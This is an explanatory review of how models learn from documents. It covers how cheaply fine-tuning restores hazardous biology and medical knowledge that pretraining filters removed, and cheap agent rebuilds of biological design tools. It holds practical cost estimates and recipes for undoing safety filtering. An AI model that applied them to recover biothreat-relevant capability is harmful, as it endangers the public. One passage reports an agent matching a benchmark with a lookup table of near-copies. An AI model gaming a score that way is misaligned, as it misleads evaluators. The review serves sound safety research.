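In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported little evidence of learning, and learning scores that month were close to zero or negative. That finding was out of date by October, when Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five additional objectives from practice in one setting and other leading models had gained two or three.

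The scores also depend on details of the set-up unrelated to the game. When Epoch AI lowered the amount of text a model could accumulate before the software summarised it, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. An outside audit concluded that the models can learn more than they show on the test. Epoch AI broadly agreed, and wrote that the benchmark probably does not measure the upper bound of what models can learn this way.

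### Search and tools

In nearly all of these experiments, someone had already chosen the right text. An agent that searches for itself can also fail to find it. For example, if an agent found the right paper 60% of the time and, when it did, used it correctly 70% of the time, it would succeed 42% of the time. Dou and colleagues note that tests in which models look things up rarely show whether a failure came from finding the text or from using it. Search can still make a large difference, as database access did for the protein-folding agents in *Dream-Folding-Bench*.

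An agent can also get around missing knowledge by building tools. It may be unable to design a protein itself but able to write and train a small specialised program that can. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested whether coding agents could rebuild three biological AI tools from limited published information (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026, *ReproBAIT*). The first, ProteinMPNN, proposes amino-acid sequences for a given protein shape. The second, RFdiffusion3, generates new protein structures, though the team tested only its simplest function. The third is a commercial program for designing molecules, which the team did not name.

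Each agent worked for 12 hours with one graphics processor and no internet access. It received the training data and either the abstract of the tool's paper or the full text. The team scored the finished program on a measure from the original publication and expressed the result as a percentage of the original tool's score. The table shows the average of three attempts.

| Agent | ProteinMPNN, abstract only | ProteinMPNN, full paper | RFdiffusion3, abstract only | RFdiffusion3, full paper |
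|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0 | 109.5 | 19.6 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1 | 90.5 | 101.1 (lookup table) | 99.6 (lookup table) |
| Kimi K3 | 87.1 | 92.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9 | 76.7 | 2.1 | 18.2 |

On the commercial tool, all four agents averaged between 99% and 102% with either kind of text. The score only measures whether the generated molecules are chemically valid, and there was almost no room for improvement. Muthupandiyan and colleagues don't take scores above 100% as evidence of better tools, because the agents were optimising for a single number and the original developers were not.

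The scores in the RFdiffusion3 column can be misleading on their own. GPT-5.6 Sol appears to have matched the original, but it built a lookup table of known proteins instead of training a generator, and 86–98% of its outputs were near-copies of entries in a public database. Claude Opus 5 reached about 60% in its best attempts, but almost all of its structures lacked beta sheets, a common element found in 98 of 100 structures from the real tool. The team counted none of the attempts as a clear reproduction. However, the original developers' training code scored 0% within the same 12 hours, so the budget may have been too small, and the same agents might succeed with a larger one.

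On ProteinMPNN, the agents scored an average of 7.7 points higher with the full paper than with the abstract alone. If we treat the abstract-only score as the closed-book score and 100% as the ceiling, GPT-5.6 Sol closed (90.5 − 82.1) / (100 − 82.1), or 47%, of the gap between them. The formula can't be applied to Claude Opus 5, which already scored above 100% with the abstract alone. None of these figures is precise, because each condition had three attempts and their scores varied widely. On the other two tools, the full paper made no clear difference.

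One reason may be that the agents already knew the material. ProteinMPNN has been public since 2022. Muthupandiyan and colleagues used a model to screen the transcripts for possible recall of details that the agent had not been given, and it flagged 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, compared with four of 24 for RFdiffusion3 and three of 24 for the commercial tool. Another reason may be general skill at machine learning, because an agent that knows how to train such programs may need only a short description of the goal. *ReproBAIT* is therefore better evidence of what agents can build than of what they learn from a paper.

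The training data may matter more than the text when estimating reachable capability. The agents received the data ready for use, and an attempt cost about $13 to $31 on average. Under those conditions, keeping the code private did little to protect the commercial tool, at least for the one function tested. Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest more research on controlling access to data. The corpus D in the definition of R should therefore include datasets as well as papers, because a developer who counts only the papers will underestimate what an agent can reach.

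### Can't people read it themselves?

The objection from O'Brien and colleagues, that people could find public text without the model, applies to all of this work. Testing it requires a different measurement from R. The relevant quantity is uplift, the improvement in what a person achieves:

U = s(person + text + model) − s(person + text).

A model could score 90% on an open-book exam and have an uplift of zero, because the person would have scored 90% without it.

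The objection is convincing when the text states the answer. If laypeople find a question trivial once they have the abstract, they don't need a model to read it to them, though they may need help finding it. Casper and colleagues' reply, that experts search their field better than outsiders do, applies to finding the abstract. A filtered model has less of this advantage than an unfiltered one because it is also something of an outsider.

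For harder tasks, the main obstacle is using the text rather than getting access to it. Anyone can download the paper on ProteinMPNN, but few people could turn it into a working program within a day. Muthupandiyan and colleagues cite OpenFold, a project in which dozens of academics worked to retrain the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 from scratch. The tools that their agents rebuilt successfully were much simpler, so the two efforts are not directly comparable, but the agents needed only tens of dollars and no expert to guide them. People also need time to study. Epoch AI allowed its human players up to 60 hours to learn one board game, whereas a user can run many copies of a model at once.

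Controlled trials of uplift have given mixed results. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI tested 50 biology experts and 50 students, and gave half of each group GPT-4 in addition to the internet. Average accuracy was higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller trial of written planning for its *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), Anthropic found that people with only the internet averaged 25%, while people who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of practical work with 153 novices in a real laboratory, where 5.2% of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only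 the internet.

The control groups in these trials could read public text, so the trials address the objection, and the Anthropic result is evidence against its general form. But the models' training data had not been filtered to remove the subject, so their help may have come partly from knowledge in their weights and partly from their skill at explaining what participants found online. A trial could separate the two by giving a third group a model that had never trained on the subject and had to look everything up. If that group did no better than people with the internet alone, O'Brien and colleagues' objection would hold for that model and that task.

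## How does fine-tuning on documents add knowledge, and is there a ceiling?

A model fine-tuned on a set of documents can answer questions about them without having them in its context. How much it can answer depends heavily on how the text is prepared, so a disappointing result may only mean that the preparation was poor.

### What one pass over a document does

Fine-tuning on a document usually works just like pretraining. At each position the model predicts the next token. The training software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Large shifts would damage what the model already knows.

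One training pass over a document makes its tokens slightly more probable in context. Ordinary phrases were already fairly probable, so the model soon continues the text in the right style and vocabulary. A particular date or name starts out very improbable, and a few small increases rarely make it the model's first choice. The model may therefore write a convincing continuation of a document about a land tax but get the rate wrong.

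Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much repetition it takes to store such a detail. They trained an adapter on a small model and planted eight-digit identifiers of invented users in the training data. The adapter's memory of an identifier, in bits, is

m = log₂(number of possible identifiers) − log₂(1 / p),

where p is the probability the model gives to the correct one, and negative results count as zero. A complete identifier is worth 26.4 bits. After three passes over the data, the adapter had stored an average of 4.5 bits of the identifiers that appeared once in the training set, 18.9 bits of those that appeared four times, and 23.8 bits of those that appeared 16 times. Storing 4.5 bits leaves 21.9 missing, which corresponds to a chance of about one in four million of producing the right number. With 23.8 bits stored, the chance is about one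 in six.

The 36 identifiers total only 950 bits, and an adapter of that size should have room for millions of bits. The rare identifiers were missing because the model was trained on them too few times.

### Knowledge that works in one direction

Repetition alone doesn't make a fact usable. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. One was that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time*. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. In one set of facts the name always came before the description, and in another it always came after.

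When the training text gave the description before the name, the largest model supplied the right name for 96.7% of descriptions but the right description for only 0.1% of names. When the text gave the name first, the model was right 50.0% of the time in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. In the reverse direction, it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one, so it had not learned that direction even partially. Larger models, a bigger dataset and extra facts shown in both orders did not help.

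The training step explains much of this. A sentence that starts with the name raises p(description | name), while the reversed question needs p(name | description). Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(name | description) = p(description | name) × p(name) / p(description).

Training on a sentence of the form "A is B" adjusts the weights to make B more probable given A. It does not apply the rule that "A is B" implies "B is A", so it does not also make A more probable given B. However, models can easily reverse the sentence when it is in the context window.

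Other ways of training largely remove the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, reached about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%, and that a modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text both forwards and backwards, with names left intact, and got far better results on reversed questions. The near-zero scores therefore reflect one training procedure, and a tester who used only that procedure would badly underestimate R.

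### Turning a small corpus into a large one

If models can draw conclusions from text in the context window but not from text they were fine-tuned on, a natural remedy is to write out the conclusions and train on those too. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave the model the same material in its context window and, separately, through fine-tuning. Most of the material stated facts using nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", so the model could not have seen those facts before.

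The model reversed Berglund and colleagues' facts about celebrities almost perfectly when the facts were in its prompt, but almost never after ordinary fine-tuning. It also did much better on simple logical deductions when the facts were in its prompt. The difference was smaller for a larger network of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects. There, fine-tuning alone beat chance on reversals, perhaps because other facts in the network supported the answer. Neither method did well on categories with only one fact in the training data.

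Lampinen and colleagues then had a model read the training documents and write out rephrasings, reversals and inferences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then did about as well as the model given the documents to read, and in many cases better. The corpus D had not grown, but the extra computation had turned what the documents implied into text that the model could learn from. They tested only one model, and nonsense words may hinder it in ways that real terms would not.

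Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, did this on a larger scale, with 265 articles and short books totaling about 1.3 million tokens. They tested how well Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, could answer four-option questions about the texts without access to them. Its score started at 39.5% and fell after training on the texts themselves. The researchers suspect that heavy training on such a narrow set of texts damaged the model's general English, and that each fact appeared in too few forms.

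Their method, EntiGraph, uses a language model to list the people, places and concepts in a book, then to write short texts on how two or three of them are related, for many combinations. This produced 455 million tokens, 350 times the length of the originals. Training on this text for two passes raised the score to 56.2%. Simple paraphrasing gave much smaller improvements per token, so variety seems to matter as well as volume.

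Retrieval, in which software searches the books and puts the most relevant passages in the context window, raised the original model's score by 20.9 points. Training on the rewrites raised it by 16.7 points, about 80% as much.

Fine-tuning can outperform retrieval, which until recently appeared to be the better method. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran four existing rewriting recipes on the same books with up to 700 million tokens. All four levelled off below retrieval, even when a much larger model did the rewriting. They then trained on an equal mix of rewritten documents and questions with explained answers. Accuracy kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens and overtook retrieval. Focusing each rewritten document on a specific question improved the result further.

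| Accuracy on questions about the books | Yang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Han and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with retrieval | 60.4% | 65.3% |
| Trained on rewrites, no documents | 56.2% | 68.2% |
| Trained on rewrites, with retrieval | 62.6% | 69.7% |

The final recipe beat retrieval in five of six tests, which covered two models on each of fiction, medical records and financial reports. The four earlier curves plateaued, and someone who saw only those could easily have mistaken the plateau for a ceiling. Combining training with retrieval did best, which is another reason to test the two together.

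Part of the improvement probably belongs in the elicitation bracket, as defined for the land-tax exam. When Han and colleagues replaced the questions about the books with questions about medical records, the mixture still worked better than rewritten documents alone. Those questions contained nothing about the books, so they must have taught the model something general about recalling what it had learned. Questions about the books worked better still, so they also taught content.

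Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the rewriter, and it may have added knowledge of its own, even though R allows text on the subject only from D. The risk seems modest for little-known stories, but it would be serious for a field that the rewriter knows and the trained model does not. Han and colleagues also got considerably better results with a stronger rewriter. R for an old open-weight model can therefore rise when a better rewriter appears, even if the corpus stays the same.

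None of this takes much computing. Han and colleagues estimate that the run that used the most, including the rewriting, needed 1.3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or 18.5 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip at its advertised peak speed. The real time would be several times longer. Larger models also seem to need less text. By extrapolation, a model with 14 billion weights would match retrieval with rewrites totalling 102 times the original text, while one with 1.7 billion would need 813 times. The user doesn't need the test questions in advance, because EntiGraph and the prompt-based method in *SPA* (2026) both work from the documents without them.

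### Facts that no document states

A rewriter spells out what documents imply before training starts, but a model can sometimes make the inference during training, without a rewriter or written reasoning. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance or direction between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. None of the statements included the city's real name. One distance places the city on a circle around a known city, and a few such circles together are enough to identify it as Paris.

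The researchers hid five cities in the training data this way, with about 5,000 statements for each. When asked what a hidden city was, without seeing any of the statements or reasoning in writing, the model named the city correctly 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred to answer questions about the local food, giving the correct answer a probability of 57% when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

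In other tasks, a model trained only on the inputs and outputs of simple functions could often write down the functions. Models trained on individual coin flips gave slightly different estimates for coins that land heads 70% and 80% of the time. In a harder task, where the data mixed two unnamed functions, the model beat the baseline but did badly.

A model can infer from a list of distances that a labelled city is Paris, yet fail to reverse a sentence about a film director, probably because of what training rewards. Linking the label to Paris improves the prediction of thousands of distances at once, and the model already knows a lot about Paris. Learning to recall the director's name from the description doesn't improve any prediction when the name always comes first in the training text.

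A model can infer something broader than a fact from fine-tuning. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to give nineteenth-century bird names, and it then behaved as if it came from the nineteenth century in other contexts too.

Deleting every sentence that states a fact from the training data may still leave enough evidence to infer it. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* looked for listed terms, so it could not catch a set of documents that implied a removed fact without using those terms. It is unclear how often models make such inferences from ordinary text. Treutlein and colleagues gave their models thousands of clean clues about one thing, and even then the results varied with the wording of the question. In 2024 they thought it unlikely that models of the time could infer anything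 complex enough to matter for safety. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, and a current model could also recall several distances and work out the location in writing, which their experiment did not allow.

### Is there enough room in an adapter?

Every experiment gives a lower bound on R, but a theoretical limit on how much weights can store might seem to give an upper bound. Researchers have measured this capacity in two main ways.

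Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people and measured how many bits of facts they learned. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities, for example, counts as log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. Models stored about 2 bits per weight if they saw each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit if they saw it 100 times. They could use these facts to answer questions. When the training data contained seven parts irrelevant text to one part biography, models that saw each fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much as they did without the irrelevant text. Marking the biographies with a special token cut the loss to a factor of two.

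*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used strings of random tokens instead. These have no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The researchers added strings until the total memorised stopped growing, and found a maximum of about 3.6 bits per weight. That figure includes everything the model memorised, whether or not it could use the content.

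The number of bits a model stores per weight depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per weight when models memorised random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range for facts. For adapters, Tan and colleagues measured 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight on a very small model and 2.0 to 2.5 on larger ones, and the amounts were still rising when training stopped.

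At 2 bits per weight, an adapter with 10 million weights can store 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li assume that an average textbook has 400 pages of 400 words, or 160,000 words in total. The amount of information in those words depends on how it is counted.

| What the adapter has to store | Bits per word | Bits per textbook | Share of the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain text file, six characters a word, uncompressed | 48 | 7.7 million | 38% |
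| The exact wording, compressed (a generous allowance) | 10 | 1.6 million | 8% |
| The facts alone | 0.7 | 0.11 million | 0.5% |

The last row uses Allen-Zhu and Li's rough estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, 20.5 billion words together, contain under 14 billion bits of knowledge. Even uncompressed, the book fits more than twice. In Tan and colleagues' worst comparable non-zero result, an adapter attached only to a model's attention layers stored 0.53 bits per weight. At that rate, the compressed book would still fit three times. If space did run short, the user could train a bigger adapter or divide the material among several small ones, as *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) suggests.

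A good exam score needs even less storage. The answers to the 868 robust questions in WMDP-Bio take two bits each, or 1,736 bits in all, which about 900 weights could hold. Limited storage therefore would not rule out a perfect score, although the procedures may not contain the answers.

The failures described earlier also occurred in models with plenty of spare capacity. At 2 bits per weight, Llama 3 8B can hold about 16 billion bits, while Yang and colleagues' books contain about 26 million, even at 20 bits per token. Pretraining has already used some of that capacity, but the rest was almost certainly enough for the books. The model learned badly from the books because of the form they were in.

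### Other limits

All these storage figures are lower bounds, because a better training method might store more. The size of the weight file sets a true upper bound because, as Morris and colleagues note, weights can't contain more information about the training data than they contain in total. An adapter that uses 16 bits for each of 10 million weights therefore holds at most 160 million bits, enough for 100 compressed textbooks. This limit is certain, but it is too high to be useful for bounding what someone could learn from one textbook.

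Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives a reward for good ones, is also limited in how much it can teach. If the reward is only right or wrong, each attempt supplies at most about one bit. Tan and colleagues used 2,000 prompts with eight attempts each and three passes, which made 48,000 attempts, so the rewards could carry at most 48,000 bits. The training stored none of the planted identifiers, because the model never guessed an eight-digit one and rarely guessed even a two-digit one. Anyone who has the documents can avoid this trial and error by training on the text directly.

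Yang and colleagues offer a limit based on the content of the corpus. In their simplified model, the documents state links between pairs of V entities, and each entity links to λ others on average, chosen at random. If the documents link A to B and B to C, rewriting can add the link from A to C. It can never add a link between entities that no chain connects. For a large number of entities and λ above 1, unlimited rewriting brings the share of pairs the model knows to about

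λ/V + (1 − ρ)²,

where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1)). With 1,000 entities and λ = 1.5, the documents state 0.15% of all possible links, and the ceiling is about 34%.

Of these theories, this one comes closest to giving a ceiling on knowledge, but the ceiling is very sensitive to the theory's inputs. Raising λ from 1.5 to 2 lifts it from 34% to about 64%. A pretrained model already has links of its own, and general knowledge that nobody has listed could supply that extra half link per entity. The calculation also assumes that a model memorises the links it is trained on and never generalises beyond them, whereas GPT-3.5 identified Paris from distances alone. Yang and colleagues fitted a more general version of the formula to their results, and it matched well up to 455 million tokens, but accuracy was still rising at that point, so the experiment never reached the plateau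 that the theory predicts.

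## How much fine-tuning fills a gap left by filtered training data?

Cost might limit what fine-tuning can teach a model, though storage space puts no useful limit on it. If a developer filters a subject out of pretraining and restoring it costs millions of dollars, few people will manage it. Researchers estimate this cost with twin models.

They pretrain two models with the same architecture, the same settings and the same amount of text, but remove the subject from one corpus. Then they fine-tune the ignorant twin on the missing subject and record when it catches up:

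n* = the smallest number of fine-tuning tokens n for which s(filtered model after n tokens) ≥ s(unfiltered model).

The score s can be an exam result or negative held-out loss. Researchers estimate the cost of training on n* tokens using the rule of thumb that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a model with N weights needs about 6 × N × n* operations to catch up.

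The target is the unfiltered twin's score. Most released models have no such twin, so nobody knows what they would have scored if trained on the unfiltered data. A measured n* is an upper bound on the number of tokens needed to catch up, since better settings may need fewer. If the filtered model never catches up, the experiment shows only that one recipe failed within one budget. Fine-tuning can also raise the filtered model's score above the twin's.

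### 305 million tokens of biology

O'Brien and colleagues compared two filters in *Deep Ignorance*. The stronger one used only the list of biology terms, which a language model had compiled from about 15,000 papers. On a set of labelled documents, the list caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The weaker filter sent flagged documents to a small classifier, which could restore harmless ones, but it did so only for the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens.

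| | Robust multiple choice | Cloze | General knowledge (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Stronger filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

Guessing scores about 25% on both biology tests, so the filters removed roughly half of the model's lead over guessing on one and nearly all of it on the other. The model's general knowledge hardly changed. Even with the classifier running throughout, filtering would have added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

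O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the 24,453 biology papers that the WMDP team had collected. They made two passes through the papers, for a total of 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps (updates of the weights). They ran this attack four times, twice on all the weights and twice with LoRA. The papers include those that specialists used to write the test questions, so a more relevant corpus would be hard to find.

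The filtered models showed what O'Brien and colleagues call substantial resistance throughout, and lasted more than ten times as long as models protected by unlearning. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe the same result less favourably, as a recovery that takes up to 10,000 steps. Either way, the fine-tuning was inexpensive. O'Brien and colleagues report that it took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which is about 34 chip-hours, or $170 at $5 per chip-hour.

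Even $170 is probably too high for a single attack. Maiwald and colleagues take the 17 hours to cover all four runs and put one run at about $50. The pretraining figures support them. Pretraining on 550 billion tokens took about 15,600 hours of H100 time, so 305 million tokens at the same speed would take

15,600 × (305 million / 550 billion) ≈ 8.7 chip-hours.

Four such runs take about 35 chip-hours, almost exactly the reported total. One attack therefore used about 1/1,800 of the pretraining compute. The most heavily tested filter in this literature has withstood attacks that each used about $50 of fine-tuning.

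O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They also say that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst case. The University of Oxford (2025) was less careful in its press release, which quotes Stephen Casper, one of the two lead authors, as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. The experiment can't support that claim, because the same models answered well when given an abstract.

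The attack may also have been weaker than it needed to be. It trained the model on the unaltered papers, and the one variant that mixed in encyclopedia text didn't help. In the earlier experiments with articles and books, a model learned far more from rewritten versions than from the raw texts. Rewriting the biology papers would have cost more than $50, but probably not much more for a determined attacker. Until someone tries this on a filtered model, the 10,000 steps are evidence about only one way of teaching from those papers.

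The unfiltered model's score was also a low target for fine-tuning to reach. O'Brien and colleagues stopped pretraining once that model passed 50% on the full WMDP-Biology test. It scores 43% on the robust questions, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a slightly larger open-weight model trained on far more text, scores 65%. A filtered model could therefore match the unfiltered one and still score far below a model that anyone can download.

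### What a 7,000-fold slowdown measures

Before any fine-tuning, researchers can measure how much knowledge a filter has kept from the model. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained models from scratch on the rest. Filtering reduced the models' lead over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, so a model that had been 12 points above guessing would now be 8 points above. The stronger filter in *Deep Ignorance* had a larger effect, removing 42% of the lead on the robust questions. Neither percentage measures how hard it would be to teach the model the missing material.

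Rathi and Radford report a 7,000-fold slowdown for medicine, the most striking figure of this kind. They pretrained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages. The milder form of their word-level filter lets the model read medical words but doesn't train it to predict them, while the stricter form replaces each one with a placeholder. With either form, the largest model scored near chance on two medical exams. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a model trained with the milder form gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as the causes.

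To calculate the slowdown, Rathi and Radford first plotted the medical loss of their unfiltered models against the computing spent on pretraining. Such curves tend to follow a power law,

L = a × C^(−α),

where C is the computing spent and α says how quickly the loss falls. They then took a filtered model's loss and read off how much computing an unfiltered model would have needed to do equally badly. The slowdown is the filtered model's computing divided by that amount.

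Here is an example with an invented curve, L = 3 × C^(−0.05), for models that each used 10,000 units of computing.

| Model | Medical loss | Computing at which an unfiltered model has this loss | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1.89 | 10,000 units | 1 |
| Whole documents removed | 2.24 | 333 units | 30-fold |
| Medical words removed | 2.95 | 1.4 units | 7,000-fold |

The losses in the first and last rows differ by only 56%. The slowdown is so much larger because

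slowdown = (filtered loss / unfiltered loss)^(1/α),

and with α = 0.05 this raises the ratio of the losses to the 20th power. It also makes the result very sensitive to the slope. For the same pair of losses, a slope of 0.06 would give a slowdown of about 1,600, and a slope of 0.04 would give about 64,000.

Rathi and Radford's own 7,000-fold figure also appears to lie outside the range they measured. They trained larger models on proportionally more text, so training compute grew roughly with the square of model size. Their smallest model would have used about 890 times less compute than their largest. An unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute than the largest would have about 22 million weights, about a third as many as the smallest in the series. The true slowdown could be several times higher or lower, though it would still be large.

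Even an exact figure would come from the wrong kind of training for estimating what capabilities a filtered model could reach. It compares two pretraining runs that start from scratch and include medicine only as part of general web text. Someone who fine-tunes a filtered model starts with one that has already learned English and much of biology, and can choose to train it only on medical papers.

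Rathi and Radford measured this separately by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered model's loss. At 1.8 billion weights, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, and the model with medical words removed needed 13 times as many. Removing words instead of documents therefore increased the fine-tuning tokens needed about ninefold, although it made the slowdown more than 200 times as large.

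### Matching a medical twin in seconds

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports in absolute terms how much fine-tuning a filtered model needs to catch up. Glarou and Jaggi followed Rathi and Radford's set-up with models of 113 million to 1.03 billion weights. They ranked web documents by medical content and removed the most medical ones until a fifth of the tokens were gone. They then asked whether the removed documents could be used to make the model harder to teach.

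After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, Glarou and Jaggi added one that raised the loss on medical documents instead of lowering it. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

ordinary text: θ ← θ − η∇ℓ
medical text: θ ← θ + cη∇ℓ,

where θ is the weights, η the step size, ∇ℓ the gradient of the loss and c the strength of the suppression. This adds about 2% to the computing cost. The table shows how many tokens of biomedical papers, taken from the PubMed archive, each model then needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed papers.

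| Model size (weights) | Documents removed | Medical words removed | Documents removed, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, the suppressed model needed 20 times as many tokens to catch up as the filtered one, and suppression did little harm to general ability. Both amounts are still small. The filtered model needed about 100,000 tokens, which is about 75,000 words, or half a textbook. That is two or three steps at the batch size Rathi and Radford used for their fine-tuning. The suppressed model needed 2.09 million tokens, or about ten textbooks. On one H100 chip running at a third of its peak speed, the filtered model would catch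 up in about two seconds and the suppressed one in under 40, at a cost of less than five cents.

It is hard to believe that a model learns medicine from half a textbook in two seconds, and it probably doesn't. The filtered model practised on PubMed papers before the comparison, while its unfiltered twin had only ordinary pretraining on web pages. Fine-tuning quickly teaches a model the style of a scientific paper, and that lowers the loss on every sentence. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 tokens in a paper are routine and 100 depend on medical knowledge. If the filtered model becomes better than its twin by 0.1 on each routine token and stays worse by 0.9 on each medical one, the two differences cancel:

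900 × 0.1 = 100 × 0.9.

The average losses are then equal, even though the filtered model has learned much less medicine. These numbers are invented, but fine-tuning an otherwise identical unfiltered model on the same papers would show how realistic they are.

Glarou and Jaggi also measured how much probability the models gave to correct answers on medical exams. They continued training the two larger models to 0.08% of the pretraining tokens. For the largest, that is about eight times what the suppressed model needed to match its twin on PubMed, which was the study's criterion for catching up. The suppressed model was still worse at the exam questions than the model with filtering alone.

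Another experiment by Glarou and Jaggi shows that a model's initial loss on a filtered subject poorly predicts how much fine-tuning it needs to learn that subject. Training software uses running averages of past gradients to adjust each update. They normally kept separate averages for ordinary and suppression steps, but in one test with a 113-million-weight model, they let the two kinds of step share averages. The shared version's medical loss was 10.99 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 for the separate version. Yet the two versions needed almost the same amount of fine-tuning to catch up, 1.62 and 1.66 times as much as filtering alone. Most of the shared version's extra loss disappeared within the first few steps. A developer who chose the version with the higher medical loss at release would choose the wrong one, since sharing also did much more damage to the model's performance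 on biology.

### Proteins and genomes

Developers of biological models rely heavily on filtering training data, because they usually publish the weights and cannot monitor use afterwards. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested how well the effects of filtering last in protein language models, which learn to fill in hidden amino acids in a sequence. They pretrained models with the widely used ESM-2 architecture, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion weights. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8% of the database entries.

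Filtering out viral proteins weakened the models mainly on viral proteins, and the effect was stronger in larger models. In one test, a model ranks mutations by their effect on a protein, and the ranking is compared with laboratory measurements. At 3 billion weights, filtering lowered the average rank correlation by 0.124 for viral proteins and left it almost unchanged for other proteins. The models also learned little about one viral family from others. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families, performance fell mainly on those families.

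Fine-tuning on the removed sequences then restored nearly all of the lost performance. The table shows how much computing was needed by the models trained on the most strictly filtered data, in units of 10¹⁸ operations. Each result is a range because the researchers tested the models only at intervals.

| Model size (weights) | Predicting hidden amino acids | Ranking mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | under 0.15 |
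| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

The most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours of H100 time, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. As a side effect, the model with 650 million weights became slightly worse at non-viral proteins. One viral family accounted for most of the original damage, so Maiwald and colleagues also left that family out of the fine-tuning data. The other families recovered at about the same cost, so the result doesn't depend on a single easy family.

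Fine-tuning the filtered 3-billion-weight model only on laboratory measurements for non-viral proteins raised its average correlation on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model as first tested. In the terms of the land-tax exam, this looks like elicitation, since the new data contained nothing about viruses. But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead by 0.091. Comparing a fine-tuned filtered model with an unfiltered model that wasn't fine-tuned therefore greatly overstates how much of the gap closed, the same problem as in the PubMed comparison. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same fine-tuning to a model that had already recovered on viral sequences. That model performed as well as the unfiltered one, so its recovery was more than familiarity with the test.

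Filters on released genome models are harder to judge because there are no unfiltered versions of these models to compare them with. The developers of Evo 2, a large open-weight model trained on DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on excluded viral genomes, and some of the capabilities that the filter was meant to limit improved. Without an unfiltered Evo 2, nobody can say whether fine-tuning restored a small part of what the filter had removed or all of it.

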